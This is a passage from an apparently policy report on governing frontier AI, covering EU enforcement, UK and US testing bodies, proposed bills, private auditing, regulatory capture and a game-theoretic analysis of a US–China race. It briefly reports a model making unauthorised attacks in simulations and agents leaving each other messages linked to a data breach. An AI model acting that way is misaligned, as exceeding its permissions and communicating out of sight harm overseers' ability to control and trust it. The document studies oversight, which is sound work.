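American pressure could also delay a decision. When the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Researchers and campaigners still asked the Commission to use its new powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups involved, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*),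 and four of those months have now passed.

The AI Office also needs to be able to check what companies tell it. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complain that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use every enforcement step up to market removal. If the AI Office couldn't verify those claims, it would struggle to defend a removal order in court, since most of its evidence would have come from the company subject to the order.

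### Britain's missing step

UK AISI can tell a developer about a dangerous test result, and the developer often fixes the problem, but no British official has a specific power to hold back a frontier model. For example, nobody had to act on the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations. A similarly worrying result for a medicine could lead to a refusal of approval or a recall.

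UK AISI also has some influence through existing regulators, since it feeds its findings into their work, according to Transformer. A sector regulator could perhaps tell a bank or a hospital not to use a particular model. That would protect the bank's customers or the hospital's patients, but the model would still be available to attackers.

An advantage of Britain's informal arrangement is that developers have less to fear from sharing a model with an institute that can't punish them. If the institute could block a release, they might share less unless the law required it. Parliament could avoid part of this problem by giving the power to a separate regulator, which would use the institute's results as evidence. Parliament would still have to make access compulsory, because developers would know the results were going to the regulator.

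American decisions can also cut off British access. The June order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so on its face it applied to UK AISI's testers. Having its own power to block a model would not have let the British government restore access to this one.

### Seven weeks against five years

A model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about seven weeks. The table below compares this with the time governments take to act. The last column divides each period by seven weeks to show how many times the leading model would change in that time.

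| Process | Time | Changes at the top |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to enforcement for general-purpose models (August 2026) | 63 months | 39 |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force (August 2024) to the same enforcement date | 24 months | 15 |
| US agency rule, from proposal to enforcement (illustrative) | 18 months | 11 |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach to a formal EU investigation, if one opens in mid-December | 5 months | 3 |
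| NSA review under the American AI Security Act, with an extension | 60 days | 1 |
| Export-control order of June 2026, from warning to shutdown | Under 2 days | 0 |

The figure for US rules is an assumption, since times vary widely. An agency usually has to publish a draft, take comments, answer them and give companies time to comply, and a lawsuit can add years. The figure excludes the time before the first draft and the time Congress would need to pass a law authorising the rule.

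The count of 39 exaggerates how outdated the EU Act is. Models improved more slowly in 2021, and a new leader on an index may be only slightly better than the last. A general duty to assess risks also applies equally to new and old models. But the Commission's original proposal came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

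The calculation also shows why developers fear delay. The 18 days that Fable and Mythos spent under the June order were more than a third of a typical model's time at the top. Under the American AI Security Act, a model in the full 60-day review could lose its lead before anyone could buy it, unless its competitors faced the same wait. A review that covered every developer would be fairer than an order to one, and probably easier for companies to accept.

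### Rules that can keep up

Legislatures can shorten the delay by writing the general duty into law and leaving the details to a body that can change them faster. The EU did this for general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce large-scale risks, and a separate code of practice describes how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, X signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission can revise the code without amending the Act, but the Commission then depends partly on the companies' agreement.

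Fukuyama wrote in Persuasion in mid-2026 that technical change would overtake any detailed statute "almost immediately", so he asks how much discretion a new regulator should have. His earlier work suggests that this depends on how skilled the regulator's staff are. An office without good engineers would probably copy the developers' proposals.

A law can also set a threshold that can be updated. It could cover any model with a specified ability, such as completing a set of cyber tasks, instead of specifying a fixed amount of training computation. Testers could then replace the tasks as models master them. The June executive order works roughly like this, but its threshold is secret, so a developer may not know that its model has crossed it.

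Export-control law has a public alternative called 0Y521, a temporary category for technology that Commerce has only just decided to control. Mayer Brown suggests using it to publish the technical features that would make a model require a licence. Every developer would then know the limit, and Commerce could act faster than with a normal rule. Commerce would still need to settle whether export law covers remote access.

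A government needs an emergency power for dangers that nobody foresaw, so that it can act first and justify itself afterwards. A well-designed power could have been as quick as the June order without most of its faults. It might allow a 14-day suspension, with written reasons for the developer and a secret annex for a judge. Extending the suspension would require a test by CAISI, and the same limits would apply to any other model with the same flaw. On 12 June Anthropic itself supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided it came from a statute and was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

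According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, a draft bill that Anthropic later shared privately with legislators set the bar for blocking a model so high that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. But a low bar brings back the arbitrary power that Cato objects to, so legislators should probably name the tests that justify a suspension rather than rely on a phrase such as "catastrophic risk".

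### Four remedies compared

Congress has several proposals to choose from, which differ most in whether anyone could stop a release. In the table below, the staff numbers for the first two proposals are the proposed budget divided by what established US regulators spend per employee. The other two staff numbers are rough estimates.

| Proposal | What it could make a developer do | Staff it presumes |
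|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Nothing new | About 45 to 80 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Hire a licensed auditor | About 230 to 400 |
| American AI Security Act | Submit to NSA review and generally follow its recommendations | Perhaps 30 to 60 testers |
| New expert agency | Get approval before release, in the strongest version | 300 or more |

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make CAISI permanent and authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill would also cap how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it because the right number was not yet clear, Roll Call reported. The bill orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and get more powers. It would not oblige anyone to act on the centre's findings, so the events of June could happen again.

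The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. Developers would not have to follow their auditors' advice, so there would still be nobody who could refuse a release. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which lost it most Democrats' support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking another bill she wrote with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and may go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

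The American AI Security Act is the only one of the three that connects a government test to a binding decision. The NSA would test models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and would retest a model when its developer substantially modified it. If six developers each submitted a model every two months, the agency would receive 36 a year. It would have about three under review at a time if each review took 30 days, and about six if each took 60. At ten testers per model, it would need between 30 and 60 people, at least as many as work at CAISI now. It would also have to find biologists, whom a signals intelligence agency has had little reason to employ.

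MeriTalk reports that the bill lets a developer go ahead if the NSA misses its deadline. This protects companies from slow reviews, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default. A shortage of examiners at the FAA costs aircraft manufacturers money, whereas one at the NSA would help any developer that wanted less scrutiny. Congress could change that by letting the NSA pause the deadline when a developer has withheld information, or by guaranteeing funding for reviews.

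**A new expert agency** would be the most complete remedy and the slowest to build. Ramzanali and Lenhart want one that would enforce safety testing along with rules on competition and data protection. Fukuyama also suspects that AI needs its own regulator. He thinks Congress was wrong to put trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission, an agency designed for railways, because the economics of the two industries were so different.

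Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone furthest, with a bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it. Advanced development would stop until the department existed and had written its safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would give companies a strong reason to want the department staffed quickly. It would also put heavy pressure on officials to finish the rules before they had anyone qualified to write them.

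An intermediate plan would take less time than a new department. Congress could give the Commerce Department a suspension power, require it to use CAISI's tests, and fund CAISI at close to the $100 million in Obernolte's amendment. The testers and the people with legal power would then at least be in the same department and under the same law. Political pressure would still be a problem, because the president can fire the commerce secretary.

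### What could survive a veto

Any bill that the present Congress has not passed before the new one meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold a majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat votes in favour, an ordinary Senate bill will need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

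H.R. 9363 has the best chance. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, and the White House has asked for more money for CAISI, so the president may have no reason to veto it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours slowing AI development, suggests putting the centre's funding in a must-pass bill. Vetoing such a bill would risk a shutdown or a gap in the defence budget.

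The American AI Security Act has a sponsor from each party, but it conflicts with the president's refusal in June to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration's position may be less firm than it sounds, since Commerce imposed a licence on Anthropic ten days later and Kessler expects further rules on model releases. Supporters could try to put the NSA review into the annual defence bill. A Department of Artificial Intelligence with power over every release is much less likely, because even some groups that worry about superintelligence have not endorsed it.

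Wiblin doubts that a law strong enough to slow the companies could get past a veto at current levels of concern. Congress can still hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. The new committee chairs could start by asking for CAISI's assessment of Fable and a list of the officials who read it before 12 June.

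## Relying on outside auditors and staying independent of the industry

A government without enough specialists can rely on private auditors to check developers. In the same way, listed companies have long paid outside accountants to examine their books, and investors read the accountants' opinions. How well auditing protects the public depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, who sees the report and who can act on it. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, each company hires its own auditor and receives the report, and no official has the power to act on it.

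### The case for private verifiers

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for private verification instead of licensing. He thinks the risks of frontier AI are too varied for one licensing body to understand, and that such a body would hold too much power over a technology that affects everything. It would also face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents. Ball would have the federal government set transparency rules and pay CAISI to test for national security risks. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would inspect developers to check their claims about safeguards.

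In June, a single cabinet secretary took two models offline without publishing his evidence, which supports Ball's worry about concentrated power. Private verifiers can also specialise, so no single body has to employ both biologists and hackers. But a verifier that only checks a company's claims can't fault a company that claims very little. Ball also doesn't say who would stop a release if a verifier found a claim was false.

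### Licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In their design, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they know how to meet it. Every developer has to buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator whose clients do badly.

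Officials in a market of private regulators need less expertise because they judge the regulators' results and leave the methods to them. This could work well for common accidents. Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, but its clients' accident rate would soon reveal the leniency. For a catastrophe that might happen once in decades, officials would have no results to judge until it was too late. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and they would need experts to do that.

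California's SB 813 started out close to this design. The first draft would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. The legislature dropped this defence, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the enacted version gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which will report to the agency and the legislature each year. Without the shield, a developer can't gain legal protection by choosing a lenient certifier, but it also has much less reason to seek certification.

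Under a companion law, AB 1405, only auditors on a state register will be able to carry out the audits it covers from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must have no financial or employment ties that would impair their objectivity, and the state can remove those who break the rules. The audit report goes to the company. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months before and after auditing it. The enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, which is a weak rule because an auditor's most likely next employer is often a developer.

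Neither California law, as summarised, requires developers to hire an auditor. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Illinois soon will, under SB 315. Illinois is therefore creating demand for auditors about two years before California must have its register in place.

Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. That money would pay for registering auditors and handling complaints, but not for testing models. The upper figure equals CAISI's whole appropriation.

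### An industry regulator

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers must join FINRA and pay its fees, and its staff examine them and can fine or expel them. Such a body could pay examiners more than the civil service does. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

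Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it and approves its work. FINRA also enforces laws that Congress passed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's supervision. A similar body for AI without a statute or a supervising agency would probably be weaker.

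The small number of developers is another problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and would lose little revenue by expelling one. If a similar body were funded equally by six AI developers, expelling one would cut its budget by a sixth.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic committed to the plan, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator can see problems that a company might tidy up before a yearly audit. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI in May might have heard that its agents were leaving each other messages, eight weeks before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

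Developers can limit outside evaluators' access and ignore their findings, as the Associated Press observes. They may also supply the evaluators' tools. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach spent about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits on a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. That doesn't mean the investigators reached the wrong conclusions, but a public fund would let future investigators use another company's model. The $400,000 is equal to 4 percent of CAISI's appropriation.

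### The White House Accord

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the one-page Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The Accord has no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't specify what an auditor must test, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out.

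CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials and the signatories agreed on some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies must have any minimum standards to audit.

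The board committees will consist of each company's own directors. Trump has also talked about a separate committee of about ten people to oversee the whole sector, but the agreed timetable doesn't include one.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. But her question is a good one, because the Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

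The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could remove much of the antitrust risk by authorising joint safety standards.

The best argument for the Accord is that it got six rival companies to accept outside audits within a few months. A law requiring audits would now impose something they have already agreed to in principle. The Accord says only that it may make sense to put the commitments into law "over time".

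| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the report | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Private regulator; government checks results | Private regulator |
| California's two laws | Company being audited | Company, from a state list | Company; some auditors also report yearly to the state | Company; the state can only discipline auditors |
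| FINRA-style body | Member companies | The body uses its own examiners | The body and any agency above it | The body, if a law gives it the power |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Developer | Developer and evaluator | Developer |
| White House Accord | Company | Company | Committee of the company's board | Company |

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks for leniency. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let companies pay their evaluators themselves. A simple improvement would be for developers to pay a fee to the government, which would then choose the auditor and receive the report directly. American banks already fund their federal supervisor, the OCC, through fees.

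### What bank supervisors could not check

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors relied heavily on banks' own risk models. Since the late 1990s, international rules had let large banks use these models, with their supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. A typical model estimated the loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred.

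The reasons for this were similar to those for delegating AI safety tests. Banks understood their own trades better than officials did, and fixed rules couldn't keep up with new financial products. But a bank whose model showed less risk could hold less capital, so it had a reason to prefer an optimistic model.

Supervisors could check a model's arithmetic and compare its predictions with past losses, but they couldn't check how it would perform in conditions missing from its data, such as a nationwide fall in US house prices. The prices of mortgage securities had been stable for years, so the models estimated their risk as low.

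The SEC's programme for large investment banks, which began in 2004, was also voluntary. Bear Stearns, one of five banks that used their own models under the programme, collapsed in March 2008. The SEC's inspector general found that staff had seen warning signs, including the bank's concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the bank reduce the risk. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work" when he ended the programme that September.

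Later research suggests that some banks knew their loans were riskier than they reported to the supervisor. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans after banks there began using their own models for credit risk. The models' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, as if they knew the loans were riskier. A supervisor who compared the models' predictions with the interest rates might have noticed the discrepancy. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's safety report with the precautions its staff take when they use the model.

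### What the FAA could not check

The FAA failed to understand the 737 MAX's MCAS software partly because of how it delegated design approvals. It had long let some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. At first, the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to its own engineers. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers. There were about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office overseeing Boeing had roughly 45 people, one and a half times as many as CAISI has for all AI developers.

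Boeing's representatives worked under commercial pressure. In a 2016 company survey, later published by a House committee, 39 percent of those who replied said they had perceived possible undue pressure. During development, Boeing also raised the amount MCAS could move part of the tail from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA engineers didn't learn the size of the increase until after the first crash. A government tester who receives an early version of an AI model has the same problem, because they can't review later changes they don't know about.

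Delegation had worked tolerably well for decades before that, while flying became extremely safe. The FAA had engineers who could do much of the work themselves, and thorough accident investigations exposed mistakes. After the two crashes, which killed 346 people, Congress kept the system instead of trying to hire 1,500 more federal engineers, but it required the FAA to approve each company representative and made it illegal to put undue pressure on them.

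### What to keep in-house

Legislatures already have to supervise agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how American law handles this. Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow, and must explicitly say so when it delegates very important questions. Courts can then check whether the agency gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence, even when judges couldn't do the science themselves. Caputo applies these lessons to governments that delegate work to AI systems, but they apply equally well to private auditors.

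Such procedures would catch an auditor who hid a bad result or gave no reasons. They probably wouldn't have caught the banks' mistake, because a supervisor can follow every step of a well-documented model and still accept a false assumption in it. A government therefore needs some people who can redo the auditor's work from the beginning.

A regulator might not need many staff to check the auditors' work. The previous section used an example of 36 models a year, with ten testers on each review. If private auditors tested all 36 and officials repeated the tests on six chosen at random, with two months for each, the repeat tests would take about ten full-time staff. CAISI could probably manage that now, but it lacks the legal right to demand the models and the auditors' records.

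The government should also keep the decision about how much risk to accept. Engin and colleagues call this kind of authority the "non-delegable core", because somebody must be publicly accountable for it however good the technical advice. Auditors can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but whether the benefits justify the risk is a political question, and voters can't remove an auditor who judges it badly.

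### How industry captures a regulator

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to win regulation that benefits them, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. Frontier AI fits this pattern unusually well, with a handful of very rich companies on one side and the general public on the other.

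Lobbying is the easiest form of industry influence to measure. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on it and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. Their combined $48.5 million is almost five times CAISI's appropriation, but it overstates spending on AI lobbying because Meta and Google also lobby on many other subjects. The companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI, for example, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Even so, a developer may support a safety rule partly because its smaller rivals would struggle to pay for compliance.

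Staff movement is harder to measure. An official who hopes to join a developer next year may avoid confronting it without doing anything improper. Private auditors face the same temptation.

Briefings may be the most effective way for companies to influence legislators, because they can persuade people honestly. Companies have many legislators to brief, since lawmakers in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation cites Nvidia, which has many chip experts but whose view of chip sales is "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy". A legislator who has heard only Nvidia's explanation may come to share its view without feeling any pressure.

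### Political control of CAISI

An agency free of industry influence may still be unable to contradict the president. The White House removed CAISI's director within days of his appointment in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that when his successor, Chris Fall, left in July, a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November the head of NIST was still running CAISI as well.

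In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. Two anonymous former officials have since told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than a document, but an informal arrangement may not have been written down.

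Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and presidential discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The Super Intelligence Force, whose job is to keep America ahead in AI, has the same problem. According to Crowell & Moring, the force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which is investigating frontier developers. Ferguson could keep the two roles separate, but a company under investigation will know that he also has a political interest in its success.

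Supporters of closer ties reply that access to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible. CAISI seems to have had little influence on the June order to Anthropic, and a centre that reported directly to him might have been harder to leave out.

UK AISI has direct lines to the prime minister's office and still publishes many of its results, which shows that an institute can work closely with political leaders without keeping its findings secret. CAISI currently has the disadvantages of political control without much visible influence in return. Its staff could brief the White House every day with little harm to their independence, provided nobody there could change or suppress their findings.

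### Hiring from the companies it tests

The people who know most about frontier models come from the companies that build them. A testing agency will miss things if it refuses to hire them, but if it does hire them, its staff will have friends, former colleagues and perhaps shares at the companies they test. CAISI lost a director in April. A published rule on past employment would have either ruled him out before his appointment or protected him afterwards.

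Selling shares is the most straightforward safeguard because it removes the most direct conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth of UK AISI has shown that even a wealthy investor will sometimes do it. US tax law already lets officials who have to sell defer capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved funds. But selling doesn't stop an official from hoping for a job at the same company later.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they join a company they have tested. This makes a two-year government post less attractive, because it adds a year away from the work they know best. The government could pay them to wait. If half of CAISI's roughly 30 staff left each year and each received the top salary of $197,200 for 12 months, it would cost about $3 million, or 30 percent of the centre's appropriation. Paying them for six months instead would halve the cost. A cheaper rule would let people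 join a developer immediately but bar them from dealing with their old agency for a year or two.

Divestment and cooling-off periods don't address political pressure. A fixed term for the director could help, but only if the law also limited the president's power to dismiss them. President Trump fired James Comey in the fourth year of his ten-year term as FBI director. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the limit Congress had placed on the president's power to dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Much of the court's concern was about how much power that director held, so Congress might find it easier to protect the head of a centre that only tests models. This is a reason to leave the power to block a release with somebody else.

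A duty to publish guards against both kinds of pressure and costs very little. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with dangerous details in a classified annex for the relevant committees. Outside researchers could then see whether CAISI went easier on one company than another, and a director told to withhold a report could cite the law in response. Officials could still misuse classification to hide an embarrassing result, so the committees would need staff able to read the annex.

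## How rivalry with China changes the case for slowing down

A government with enough testers, money and legal power to hold back a dangerous model could still choose not to. In the United States, the usual reason is rivalry with China. The race argument holds that a country must not slow down because its rival would then take the lead. Someone who accepts it can think frontier AI is very dangerous and still oppose any rule that would delay it.

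### The race argument

For the United States, the argument has five premises:

1. The first country to build much more powerful AI will gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. It would be much worse for China to have that advantage than for the United States to have it.
3. China is trying to get there first, or would carry on if the United States slowed down.
4. The US lead is too short to survive a slowdown.
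5. The winner will be able to control what it builds.

If all five premises are true, the United States should not slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critical paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), describes two policies that follow: a country should avoid rules that slow its own developers, and it should try to slow its competitors. The fifth premise often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it, because a country gains little by being the first to build a system it can't control.

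President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. He set up the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known detailed argument for winning the race in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring decisive military power, and he wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to use some of that lead to work on safety. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. It says their main task is to avoid "squandering our advantage" in computing power.

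### Whether being first is decisive

Being first to build the most advanced AI may not decide the rivalry between the United States and China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't by itself give a country military dominance. That also takes factories, energy, engineers and allies, and China is strong in several of these. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise criticises the idea that whoever first builds something like AGI wins.

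So far, leads in AI have not lasted. A new model tops Epoch AI's index every few weeks, and rival developers survive. But the next stage may be different. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. If each generation speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. This is the main reason to take the first premise seriously, but it also weakens the fifth, since people would have less time to check each generation before it helped build the next.

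The third premise is about China's intentions. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that American rhetoric describes the race accurately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his 2026 chapter on the subject, "The most dangerous fiction", in its notes. If China's government isn't trying to build superintelligence first, an American rush to do so might persuade it to start. But the premise also covers the case where China continues at its present speed, which would be enough to close the gap while American developers slowed down.

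### A model of a race

The fifth premise conflicts with the others because trying to win makes a developer more likely to lose control of its system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this happens in a simple model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

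A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The second premise of the race argument is therefore a claim that *e* is high.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*).

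The table shows the results for this case and two others. In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. In the third, every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second-place team. Safety is at most 1 in all three cases.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster at low µ | Risk at higher µ |
|---|---|---|---|
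| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 0, once µ reaches *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ], once µ reaches *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ], once µ reaches *e* |

When two teams compete with *e* and µ both equal to 1 and neither knows any team's capability, each sets safety at 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If each knows only its own capability, it sets safety at half that capability. The more capable team wins, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67 percent. If each knows both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, which also averages 1/3, so the risk is again 67 percent.

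The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Own capability | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability range doubled, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, more teams increase the risk, although the effect can reverse when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Less enmity always reduces the risk. Information about capability increases it, because a team that knows it is behind or has a close rival has a reason to take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, though they also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The hazard comes from knowing who is ahead, whereas a team that could see its rival's precautions might be more willing to keep its own.

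The percentages come from arbitrary inputs and are not forecasts. The model also has a single finishing line and gives each team only one choice, whereas real developers can respond to each other for years. Its result about the number of teams is probably the most useful for governments. A law that held every American developer to the same safety level would remove their reason to undercut each other, even if China took no part. If domestic rules in both countries turned a race among five companies into a race between two countries, the risk would fall from 80 to 50 percent in the first column.

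The formula Δ/*e* also supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, that a leader with a longer lead can take more safety precautions. But the leader is no safer if it uses the whole lead to get further ahead.

### How the conclusion depends on the danger

Two small tables show why people who agree about China can disagree about racing. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country and losing 0. If both countries slow down, they share the benefits safely and get 6 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 5 to each. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the United States and the second is the payoff for China.

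| Winning is safe | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

The United States does better by racing whether China slows down (10 instead of 6) or races (5 instead of 0). China is in the same position, so both race and get 5, although both would have got 6 if they had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a country that was certain its rival would slow down would still gain by racing.

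Now suppose any race has a 40 percent chance of producing a system that nobody controls. That outcome is worth −10 to each country, whichever one built the system. A country that races alone now gets an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2.

| Racing may end in disaster | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | −4, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −4 | −1, −1 |

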